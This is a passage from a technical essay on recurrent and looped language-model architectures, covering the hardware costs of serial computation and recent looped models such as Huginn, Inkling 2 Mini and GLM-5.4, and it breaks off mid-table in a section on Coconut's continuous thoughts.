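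Developers could avoid the slowdown in pretraining by adding recurrence only for RL. Olmo 3's training GPUs spent about 75% of the RL stage idle, waiting for rollouts, so updates could have taken up to four times as long without delaying the run much. But the model would have to learn to use its new recurrent connections during RL, when a 10,000-token rollout may receive only one score.

The calculation also changes if recurrence speeds up generation. If the recurrent model takes $c$ times as long as the transformer to generate a token, the required gain is $cr + k(1-r)$. With $r$ = 60%, $c$ = 0.5 and no slowdown elsewhere, the required gain is 0.7, so the model could use 43% more tokens than the transformer and still break even. Linear-recurrent hybrids come close to this case because they train in parallel and need less cache. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated reading of weights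 and caches as the main limit on rollout speed. A nonlinear RNN that generated tokens equally fast but was ten times slower elsewhere would still need a gain of 4.3.

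## 2016 to 2026: Chips, memory and the price of a serial step

The slowdown $k$ in the break-even calculation depends on the chip as well as the network. Hardware that ran serial steps faster would lower $k$, so a nonlinear RNN would need a smaller learning advantage to break even. Chips have improved greatly since the persistent RNNs of 2016, but mostly at large matrix products.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

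The table compares five generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the figures for the first three, for servers with eight GPUs. The B200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The figures for Rubin, the 2026 generation, come from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, except for the network speed, which comes from NVIDIA. The last column is the number of texts an LSTM has to process at once to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

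| GPU | Trillion operations per second | Bits per number | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Network link (GB/s) | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 16 | 0.9 | 6 | 139 |
| A100 (early version) | 312 | 16 | 1.55 | 25 | 201 |
| H100 | 990 | 16 | 3.35 | 50 | 295 |
| B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 8 | – | 281 |
| Rubin | 50,000 | 4 | 22 | 200 | 568 |

From the V100 to the H100, arithmetic became eight times as fast, while memory became less than four times as fast. The B200 does nine times as many operations per second as the H100 but needs about the same number of texts, because a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. Rubin widens the gap between arithmetic and memory speed again. Rubin's advantage in arithmetic is much smaller at higher precision, so a network that needs 16-bit numbers would need fewer texts than the table shows.

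Serial steps have still become much faster in absolute terms. Reading the 134 megabytes of recurrent weights in the 4,096-wide LSTM layer takes 149 microseconds on a V100, 40 on an H100 and 6 on a Rubin GPU. The LSTM's speed has increased about as much as memory bandwidth, while transformer training speed has increased as much as arithmetic throughput.

The world's total stock of chips has recently moved in the other direction. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic. By this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

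### What one step costs

As memory gets faster, fixed delays make up more of each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix product on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds with NVIDIA's standard software, however small the matrices are. They report similar results for other GPUs. A program that stays on the chip for the whole sequence avoids most of this delay but has to synchronise the chip's processors at every position.

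Dividing a layer among chips adds another delay. A single message over InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, takes about 1 microsecond. An all-reduce, which sums partial results from several chips and gives each one the total, takes about 10 microseconds among eight GPUs in one server.

The next table gives the estimated time per position, in microseconds, for the 4,096-wide LSTM on H100s with 16-bit weights and a small batch. The estimates assume that exchanging hidden states takes as long as an all-reduce, and they exclude synchronisation within each chip.

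| Arrangement | Launch | Reading weights | Exchange between chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 4.5 | 40 | 0 | 44.5 |
| Eight H100s | 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Eight H100s, weights kept on the chips | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Eight chips are therefore only about four times as fast as one, even in the best arrangement. Communication takes up about 95% of the time in that step, so faster memory would hardly help.

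### FlashRNN

*FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) brought the persistent approach to the H100, keeping the recurrent weights on the chip. The H100 has 132 processors, each with 256 kilobytes of registers and 256 kilobytes of other fast memory, for a total of about 68 megabytes. When the weights don't fit in the registers, FlashRNN's main program puts the rest in the other fast memory. A simpler program reloads the weights at every position.

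With a batch of 16, the persistent program, which keeps the weights on the chip, ran the layer two to three times as fast as the simpler program, but the simpler program was faster with batches above 128. NVIDIA's cuDNN routine was also about three times as fast as the persistent program on an ordinary LSTM layer of width 768.

The team could also split the recurrent matrix into 12 blocks, called heads. Each group of 64 elements then affects only itself within the layer, which cuts the number of recurrent weights to a twelfth. They tested this in language models with 160 to 190 million weights, using LSTM layers in place of a transformer's attention. They trained the models on 15 billion tokens with eight H100s.

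| Layer that combines positions | Training time (hours) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.9 | 17.9 |
| LSTM, 12 heads, FlashRNN | 5.9 | 22.2 |
| LSTM, one head, FlashRNN | 9.9 | 22.1 |
| LSTM, one head, cuDNN | 4.5 | 25.8 |

Pöppel and colleagues describe the slowdown with 12 heads as roughly 25%, but in their timings training took twice as long. The cuDNN version was the fastest LSTM but predicted text much worse, apparently because of small numerical differences that the team could not fully explain.

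A twofold slowdown is small for a network that has to process every position in order, and splitting the matrix into heads hardly affected perplexity. But the models were small, and the LSTMs were much worse than the transformer after training on the same amount of text.

### How latency limits large training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how large a transformer's three-month training run could get before its serial chain of updates and layers became a problem. They assumed 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, and 9 microseconds for each matrix product and its communication. Latency would then start to lower utilisation at about $3 \times 10^{30}$ operations and make runs beyond about $10^{31}$ impossible. Bandwidth limits would lower utilisation much earlier, at about $10^{28}$ operations, still around a hundred times the largest run at the time. A typical matrix product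 in current transformer training takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a delay of a few microseconds makes little difference.

The same model gives a far lower limit for an LSTM. One update of the transformer takes 400 matrix products in sequence, or 3.6 milliseconds. An LSTM training on texts of 8,192 tokens takes about 16,400, or 147 milliseconds, even if its layers run staggered in time. That is 41 times as long, so the LSTM can make only a 41st as many updates in three months. Fewer updates mean less data, and less data supports a smaller model, so the largest possible run shrinks with the square of this factor:

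$$\frac{10^{31}}{41^2} \approx 6 \times 10^{27} \text{ operations}$$

With texts of 131,072 tokens, the limit falls to about $2 \times 10^{25}$, less than the largest run of 2024.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could cut the delay by at most a factor of ten, which would raise both limits a hundredfold. LSTM developers would benefit immediately, but transformer developers would benefit only once their training runs became vastly larger.

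### Processors that keep the weights on the chip

Groq built its processors around static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same chip as the arithmetic units. NVIDIA made a $20 billion deal with the company, according to 3DTested. The resulting system, Groq 3 LPX, entered full production in August 2026.

Each LPX chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, nearly seven times that of a Rubin GPU's main memory. NVIDIA's compiler also schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. This removes much of the delay before a transfer starts, because the hardware doesn't have to work out which chip can use a link.

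This hardware suits the LSTM well. At 8 bits per weight, the recurrent matrices of the 4,096-wide layer take up 67 megabytes. One LPX chip can read them in 0.45 microseconds, while an H100 takes 20 microseconds. The LPX chip does about 1.2 quadrillion operations per second, so it has to process only about four texts at once to use its full computing capacity, compared with 295 on an H100. That would nearly remove the LSTM's need for large batches.

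Memory capacity is the main obstacle. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. Training needs space for saved values as well as weights. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the saved values take up 403 megabytes per LSTM layer at 16 bits per number, which together with the weights would nearly fill a chip. Engineers could save fewer states and recompute the rest, or use the ordinary memory attached to each tray of eight chips, but both would slow training down.

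For now, companies use these processors to generate text quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Gemma 4 31B, a transformer with 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens per second on LPX with a context of 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA says today's most popular agent tools run at around 60 tokens per second. At the measured LPX speed, each token takes about 291 microseconds. Reading the 8-bit weights would take less than one microsecond if every chip in the rack read its share at once, so communication between chips and the need to run layers one after another probably limit the speed more than memory does.

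Ordinary GPUs can also generate tokens faster for each user, but ServeTheHome reports that this can sharply reduce their total output. Customers will have to pay for the speed. NVIDIA's target price for very large models on the combined LPX and Rubin system is $45 per million tokens. In one configuration, the Rubin GPUs store the KV cache and compute attention, while the LPX chips run the feed-forward layers.

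Cerebras builds each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which gives it a lot of on-chip memory. Amazon's cloud division made a deal with Cerebras in March 2026, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*.

These deals have done little for recurrent training so far. NVIDIA sells LPX for inference and recommends its GPUs for training. Neither NVIDIA nor Cerebras appears to have trained a large nonlinear recurrent language model on its SRAM-based processors.

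### The memory shortage

GPUs store weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used over 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, and prices spiked in early 2026. Epoch AI's Somala found that HBM made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

The shortage has spread to other kinds of memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that long-term agreements and AI orders take up about half the available capacity for the memory used in phones and computers, and it expects no relief until late 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes*). IDC also expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

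Expensive memory favours models with a small state. If a company serves Kimi K3 on eight Rubin GPUs with 4 bits per weight, the weights take up 175 of the 288 gigabytes on each GPU, which leaves 113 for users' texts. At a million tokens per text, that is enough for four users, but it would be enough for only one if all of K3's layers used attention.

A model that runs the same layers four times stores a quarter as many layer weights as an ordinary model of the same depth. If those weights don't fit on the chip, the GPU still has to read them again on every pass, so the design saves more memory capacity than bandwidth.

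The memory shortage favors LSTMs for serving but makes them harder to train. An LSTM needs little memory to serve because its state is tiny, but training requires enough memory to hold the saved states of hundreds of texts at once.

### Which hardware would bring recurrence back?

If arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth, transformers and chunked linear recurrences will benefit most in training, because both consist mainly of large matrix products. Nonlinear RNNs will fall further behind. A continued memory shortage would favour linear-recurrent hybrids and looped transformers, though developers can also compress a transformer's cache.

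Larger on-chip memories and faster links would most help nonlinear RNNs and models with token-to-token feedback, because they would speed up the long serial chain in training, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. But transformers would benefit just as much during generation, when they also work one token at a time.

Chips that speed up only generation could even weaken the case for recurrence in reinforcement learning. Take the earlier example in which generation makes up 60% of a transformer's training cost. If new chips make generation ten times cheaper for every design, its share falls to 13%:

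$$\frac{0.6/10}{0.6/10 + 0.4} \approx 0.13$$

A recurrent model that is 1.85 times slower at everything else would then have to learn 1.74 times as much per token to break even, up from 1.34 times. The new chips would help nonlinear recurrence only if they also sped up its training, which would require much more memory than LPX has.

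## 2018 to 2026: Layers run in a loop, from research to flagship models

Looped transformers add serial steps in depth instead of along the text, so developers can train them on ordinary GPUs. For years, only fairly small research models used the idea. In November 2026 Zhipu released a looped flagship model with 750 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped too.

### Entry, loop and exit

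Many recent designs have three groups of layers. The entry layers run once and turn the token vectors $x$ into an internal representation $e$. The middle block $F$ runs $R$ times, and the exit layers then turn the result into predictions:

$$e = \text{entry}(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F(h_r, e), \qquad \text{output} = \text{exit}(h_R)$$

In the simplest designs, the loop starts from $h_0 = e$ and doesn't use $e$ again. Others feed $e$ to the block at every pass, so it always has an unchanged copy of the input.

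Each symbol covers all positions of the text. At every layer of every pass, attention at the 500th token uses keys and values computed from the previous layer's output for the first 500 tokens, so it never needs the finished output for token 499. The chip can therefore run 1,000 tokens through the first pass together, then through the second, and each time it reads the weights, it applies them to all 1,000 tokens.

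If a model with 24 layers runs its middle 12 three times, each token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. The table compares this model with two ordinary ones, one with the same number of weights and one that does the same amount of arithmetic. All three have the same width, and the relative figures are scaled so that the first model is 1.

| | Ordinary, 24 layers | Looped, 24 layers run as 48 | Ordinary, 48 layers |
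|---|---|---|---|
| Layer weights to store (relative) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Arithmetic per token (relative) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| KV cache (relative) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| States saved for the backward pass (relative) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Serial steps, forward pass on 1,000 known tokens | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Serial steps to generate 1,000 tokens | 24,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The looped model needs about as much compute to run as the 48-layer one and saves only the memory for weights. Raschka points out that its cache doubles because each layer receives different states on each pass and so produces different keys and values.

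A looped model's penalty is about the same in training as in generation. In the earlier break-even formula, $cr + k(1-r)$, both $c$ and $k$ are 2 for this model, so the result is 2 whatever share $r$ of the compute goes to generation. The growth of reinforcement learning therefore does little to explain why loops are catching on. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) raises that explanation as a possibility, but the explanation fits recurrence along the text much better.

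A fixed number of passes also leaves the model in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but extra layers do raise the practical limit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking a changing state, about four extra layers double the length a model can handle, so going from 24 layers to 48 would multiply that length by 64.

### From one repeated layer to 64 passes

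The Universal Transformer of 2018 applies a single layer repeatedly and can give some tokens more passes than others. At each pass, a small trained function produces a halting probability for each token. The model stops updating a token once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, a token would stop after its third pass.

Later experiments showed that some tasks benefit from looping much more than others. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that a few layers, looped several times, could nearly match an ordinary model of the same total depth at addition, math problems and following a chain of lookups through a text. When they looped four layers up to 12 times, accuracy on more general tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so each doubling of depth brought roughly the same gain but added twice as much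 computation as the previous doubling.

Another 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, tested memory and reasoning separately. According to Raschka, looping hardly changed how much information a model of a given size could store, but it improved multi-step math. That makes sense if a model stores its facts in its weights, since another pass adds computation but no weights.

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, takes looping furthest. It has 3.5 billion weights and trained on 800 billion tokens. Each token goes through two entry layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two exit layers. With 32 passes through the block, that makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 passes it makes 260. The team varied the number of passes at random during training, so the user can choose it later. The model can also stop early when another pass barely changes its probabilities for the next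 token. Accuracy on HellaSwag mostly levelled off after about eight passes, while accuracy on school math and programming problems kept improving with more.

ByteDance's Ouro (2025) runs a much larger stack fewer times. The 2.6-billion-weight version runs each token through 48 layers four times, or 192 layers in all. Its developers reported that the Ouro models matched or beat much larger ordinary models. But four passes through 2.6 billion weights can take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so the result is mainly evidence that looping saves memory. A trained gate chooses which pass supplies the output, but Raschka found that the published software runs all four passes before the gate chooses, so choosing an earlier pass saves no computation.

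Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) tries to save that computation. In one version, a small router assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. In another, the router picks which tokens continue at each pass. At the smallest size tested, 135 million weights, an ordinary transformer did best. Larger Mixture-of-Recursions models matched ordinary transformers and often did better, especially with small training budgets, though several of the designs performed very similarly at the largest budget.

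Varying the number of passes from token to token complicates attention. If token 10 stops after one pass, it leaves no keys and values for the third pass, where token 11 may need them. A fixed number of passes avoids this problem, which probably helps explain why most of the models companies have released so far use a fixed number.

### Why a third pass can hurt

More passes don't always help. LoopCoder-v2, a family of code models with 7 billion weights, has versions that use one to five passes. Two passes worked best, and the three-pass version wrote worse code despite doing more computation.

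Looped models are difficult to train partly because each pass compounds what the block does to the hidden state. If each pass makes the state 30% larger, two passes make it 1.69 times as large, nine almost 11 times and 32 about 4,400 times. The gradient goes back through the same repeated layers and can explode or vanish in the same way, as it did in RNNs, but across layers instead of time steps. An ordinary network can learn to undo the growth in a later layer, but a looped block uses the same weights on every pass.

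*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarises experiments on this problem. The post's author had an AI model write the summary and had not read most of the papers, so the details may be unreliable. According to the summary, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained plain looped models with 318 million weights, which got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine. A stabilised version trained with up to 12 passes. Running more passes than in training made performance unpredictable.

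Huginn's 64 passes look like a counterexample, but its training occasionally included that many. It was therefore not completely new territory for the model.

A designer can stabilise the loop by making each pass bring the state closer to a resting point. If every pass halves the remaining distance, ten passes cover 99.9% of the original distance, and an eleventh changes almost nothing. Stability therefore limits how much a long loop can add. Predictable RNNs have a similar trade-off, because their stability makes the training signal fade.

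Fixed-point training takes advantage of such a resting point. It looks for the state that another pass would leave unchanged, $h^* = F(h^*, e)$, and calculates the training signal there:

$$\delta = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h^*} + \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h^*}\right)^{\top} \delta$$

This is the RNN's backward equation with the same $\delta$ on both sides, so a solver can find $\delta$ without going back through the individual passes. The chip doesn't have to save their states, so training memory stays the same however many passes the solver needs. Deep equilibrium models introduced this approach in 2019. It works only if the block has a resting point that the solver can find, which may take many passes.

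### Extra weights or extra passes

If memory is plentiful, looping is hard to justify. The ordinary 48-layer model in the table could reproduce the looped model exactly if some of its layers had identical weights, but its layers can also have different weights, and it has room for more facts. Researchers have long found that, for the same compute, multiplying the number of weights in a model works better than multiplying the number of passes by the same factor. A comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a paper in which running a block twice helped about as much as having 1.38 times as many weights.

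Gao and colleagues presented Loopie in July 2026 as a way past this old result. It has 20 billion weights, uses about 2 billion of them per token and runs its loop twice. One reader, commenting on the same post, attributed the advantage largely to hardware. The looped version used memory bandwidth better and ran about 30% faster for the same number of active weights, counting repeats. The team then used the time saved for a larger model.

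*SMELT* (September 2026) makes a more informative comparison because it holds the arithmetic per token, the total number of weights and the cache approximately equal. The design runs the middle half of its layers twice, which makes 1.5 times as many layer applications, so the team made the layers narrower to compensate.

In a plain transformer layer, the weights and most of the arithmetic grow with the square of the width. To keep the arithmetic constant, the layers would have to be about 18% narrower, and the model would lose a third of its weights. SMELT is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many sets of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so the team could replace the lost weights by adding experts, with little extra arithmetic.

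Raschka reports that the team estimated SMELT needs 6.8–18% less training compute for the same loss, based on experiments with up to 54 billion weights, not counting the vocabulary. That saving would be useful on an expensive run, but it is small compared with the transformer's 8-fold to 29-fold advantage over the LSTM. The estimate comes from fitted curves and holds within the range of compute studied.

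SMELT is consistent with the older finding because it uses experts to restore the weights that a looped model lacks. With those weights restored, the deeper, narrower arrangement performs slightly better.

### Fewer passes in larger models

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. Raschka notes that its developers pretrained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens. About a quarter of its 3 billion weights are in the vocabulary layers, which are outside the loop. A model with 44 different layers of the same size would need roughly 5.25 billion weights, so looping saves about 2.25 billion, or 4.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

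The Nanbeige team also tried three passes, but the small gain in quality didn't justify the slower, less stable training. Sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache's memory use but made the model worse. Training with the loop from the start worked better than adding it to a finished transformer.

The table shows how the loop has changed as models have grown.

| Model | Total weights | Layers stored | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layers run per token |
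|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 8 | 4 | 32 on average in training | 132 |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026) | 26.4 billion | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | 750 billion | 78 | 28 | 2 | 106 |

The two largest models loop only some of their layers, and neither uses more than three passes. Nobody appears to have published a test of many passes at the scale of GLM-5.4, so the small loop counts may partly reflect caution about a very expensive training run.

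### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used a form of recurrent depth similar to Huginn's. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

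This limits Astra's serial depth but doesn't determine its design. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If GPT-4 had 100, Astra could run up to 200 layers per token. That could be an ordinary 200-layer transformer, or a model with 20 entry and exit layers and a block of 45 that runs four times. Running that block 32 times, Huginn's average, would take 1,440 layers, which is over the limit.

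Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some kind of loop, but attributes its performance mainly to better training methods and data. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four passes, which assumes that the underlying stack of layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of passes OpenAI could easily raise later. Until OpenAI publishes more, Astra is weak evidence about what looping can do in frontier models.

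### Inkling 2 Mini: three passes on a laptop

The looped model from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, is much better documented. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. Each token uses 3.4 billion of the 26.4 billion weights, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. The loop contains 12 of the 24 layers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

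The loop doubles the number of layers each token goes through but raises the number of weights used by only 59%, probably because large parts of the model, such as the vocabulary layers, are outside the loop. In 4-bit and 8-bit formats, the whole model takes about 20 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

Reading the same weights repeatedly still slows generation. For its speed comparisons, Thinking Machines Lab assumed 16-bit weights and a memory bandwidth of 614 gigabytes per second. The 5.4 billion weight reads per token move 10.8 gigabytes, which limits generation to 57 tokens per second. Reading 3.4 billion weights once each would raise the limit to 90. Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token, could reach at most 11.

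Inkling 2 Mini can also use speculative decoding, since a looped transformer can check several drafted tokens together on each pass. The release includes a drafting model for this purpose (merve, 2026, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*).

In tests by Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B got the same overall score.

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
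|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token, counting repeats | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Output tokens per task | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |

Artificial Analysis estimates that Inkling 2 Mini used about 2.8 times less compute, although multiplying the rounded figures in the table gives 3.6 times less. Neither figure is much evidence about looping, because Inkling's low compute per token comes mostly from using a small share of its experts, which an ordinary mixture-of-experts model can also do.

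Thinking Machines Lab says part of Inkling 2 Mini's appeal is that it reaches answers in fewer tokens. However, it wrote 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8-27B, so the claim makes sense only in comparison with a similar model that makes fewer passes. To test this, the company trained a research version that can run with different numbers of passes. That version wrote shorter reasoning as the number of passes increased.

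The research version also provides some of the clearest evidence of what a loop adds, because its weights stay the same however many passes it makes. Without written reasoning, going from one pass to three let it handle tasks that take people about 37 seconds, up from about 16. On a test of serial reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. This makes Huginn's result look less like an exception and suggests that developers could increase the depth of at least some looped models after training.

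Extra passes also improved results on long texts. They made no difference on tests of factual knowledge, which agrees with the earlier experiments on memory. However, a model trained to work with several loop counts may do worse at a single pass than an ordinary model would, which would exaggerate the benefit of looping.

### GLM-5.4: a loop added after pretraining

Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 three days after Inkling 2 Mini. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*, the loop gives "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count". Zhipu says the model's abilities are on a par with those of models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, as 罗 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*.

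Zhipu added the loop after pretraining, converting the finished GLM-5 base model through continued training, according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026). A hands-on review on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, gives the same account. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once. Each token goes through 106 layers instead of 78, or 36% more.

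This seems to conflict with the Nanbeige team's finding that training with the loop from the start works better. Zhipu's reason for converting an existing model was that looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. Both can be right, because a loop used from the start may produce a better model for the same amount of text but requires more compute for every token of pretraining. Zhipu also already had a trained model with 744 billion weights, so converting it avoided repeating the stage that takes the most compute.

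Conversion created a problem of its own. When the second pass simply overwrote the hidden states, they grew from pass to pass, and the exit layers received inputs unlike anything in their training. Zhipu added a gate $g$ for each token and pass, which controls how much of the update the model writes back. In outline,

$$h_{r+1} = h_r + g_r \odot \left(F(h_r) - h_r\right)$$

If a pass would change a value from 4 to 8, a gate of 0.25 lets through a quarter of that change, so the value becomes 5. After training, the gates let through little of the first pass's update and all of the second's. The first pass changed values more on harder tokens.

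Zhipu also avoided most of the extra cache by having the second pass reuse keys and values from the first and store its own only for the most recent 128 tokens. At a million tokens, separate caches for both passes would have increased the cache by about 36%, while the 128-token windows add almost nothing. The short window may explain why sharing works here, since the Nanbeige team lost quality by sharing the whole cache. Some other cache-sharing methods also link the passes of neighbouring tokens, which turns the loop into a form of token-to-token feedback.

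The second pass also reuses the tokens that sparse attention selected in the first. Zhipu reports that selecting again gives nearly identical results, so the model can skip the extra search.

### The 30-billion-weight comparison

Zhipu's main evidence comes from a smaller model. It trained looped and ordinary versions with 30 billion weights each, spending about 10% more training compute on the looped one. Maier gives the scores with written reasoning turned on:

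| Test | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition math) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

AIME25 has 30 problems, so the looped model solved about 9.1 on average and the ordinary one 5.8. The gains are largest in math, science and long texts, and smaller in general knowledge and following instructions. This roughly fits the pattern in earlier research.

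The extra 10% of training compute is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because it would lower an ordinary model's loss by only about 0.5%, according to Kaplan and colleagues' fit. But Zhipu ran the comparison on its own model, the ordinary version's math score was low, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison. Zhipu also tested loops in models with 1, 4 and 750 billion weights but published figures only for the 30-billion-weight model.

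The 10% figure also understates the extra computation looping requires in use. If the small model loops the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, each token needs about 36% more layer work. The extra training computation could stay near 10% if the model ran with the loop for only about the last quarter of its training, but in use every token would need the full 36%. The looped model's answers were better and 2–15% shorter, but even a 15% cut would leave about 16% more layer work per answer.

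A more useful comparison would give the ordinary model the same amount of computation when answering, for example by letting it write more reasoning or take several attempts. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the gain is specific to looping.

### The flagship itself

Zhipu published no benchmark table for the full GLM-5.4, which 钛媒体 found unusual for the company. Its developer documentation has only a comparison with GLM-5.3, in which the new model won 51.1% of the time, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. The documentation doesn't give the tasks, the number of comparisons or the method of judging. There is therefore little public evidence for the claim that GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. Zhipu plans to release the weights after more safety work, which would let other researchers measure the effect of the loop directly.

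Early users found GLM-5.4 slow. In 钛媒体's test, it took more than two hours to build an interactive 3D model of the Hanging Gardens of Babylon, while GPT-6.2 Sol finished in under 20 minutes. The reviewer thought GLM-5.4's result was the most complete, and suspected that limited server capacity caused some of the delay. Zhipu acknowledges that the model tends to think for too long. The loop adds at most about a third to the time per token, so long written reasoning and busy servers probably account for much more of the delay.

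Zhipu wants future models to vary the number of passes, so that harder tokens get more. GLM-5.4's shared cache should make this easier, because a token that skips the second pass would still leave its first-pass keys and values in the cache, and later tokens mostly read those.

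## 2024 to 2026: Hidden states passed from one token to the next

A network that passes a high-layer hidden state from one token to the next can continue a calculation instead of restarting from the word it just wrote. This adds little time during generation, because the previous token's states have already been computed. But training with the exact hidden states can't run in parallel across tokens, as it can in looped transformers, because each token must wait until the previous one has passed through the full network.

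### How long exact training would take

The formula for an LSTM's shortest possible training run, $U \times L \times \tau$, also applies here, but $\tau$ is now the time for a whole pass rather than one layer's step. Feedback from the top layer to the bottom prevents the layers from working on successive tokens at the same time.

A run on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million makes 937,500 updates. With sequences of 8,192 tokens and 10 milliseconds per pass, the forward passes take

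$$937{,}500 \times 8{,}192 \times 0.01 \text{ seconds} \approx 77 \text{ million seconds} \approx 2.4 \text{ years}$$

If the backward passes take as long as the forward passes, the run lasts almost five years. The 1,953 sequences in each batch already run in parallel, so extra chips help only if they make a single pass faster.

Ten milliseconds is realistic for a GPU. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 10.7 milliseconds per token for an ordinary transformer generating 128 texts at once on an H100. Artificial Analysis measured 291 microseconds per token for Gemma 4 31B on Groq's chips. At that speed the forward passes would take 26 days, but those chips have too little memory for such a run.

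Fine-tuning needs far fewer updates than pretraining. A thousand updates on texts of 10,000 tokens would take about 28 hours of forward passes, so adding feedback to a pretrained model is much easier than pretraining with it.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, with a method called Coconut. They started from GPT-2, a small transformer pretrained by OpenAI. After reading a question, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at each position as the input for the next position, without choosing a token. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", it goes back to writing text.

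Nobody knows what a good continuous thought should contain, so the training data can't provide one as a target. The team used worked solutions and replaced the written steps with thoughts in stages. Suppose a solution has the steps 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 and 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, two thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two. Later stages replace more steps until the model writes only the answer. The loss is computed only on the written steps and answer, but its gradient flows back through the thoughts.

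Training with $n$ thoughts takes $n + 1$ forward passes in sequence, one for each thought and one for the remaining text. The math model used six thoughts, so it needed seven passes. That is manageable, but replacing each of 10,000 reasoning tokens with a thought would take 10,001 passes.

The table shows accuracy on school math (GSM8k) and two sets of logic puzzles. One of these sets, ProsQA, requires finding a path through a network of invented categories.

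| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
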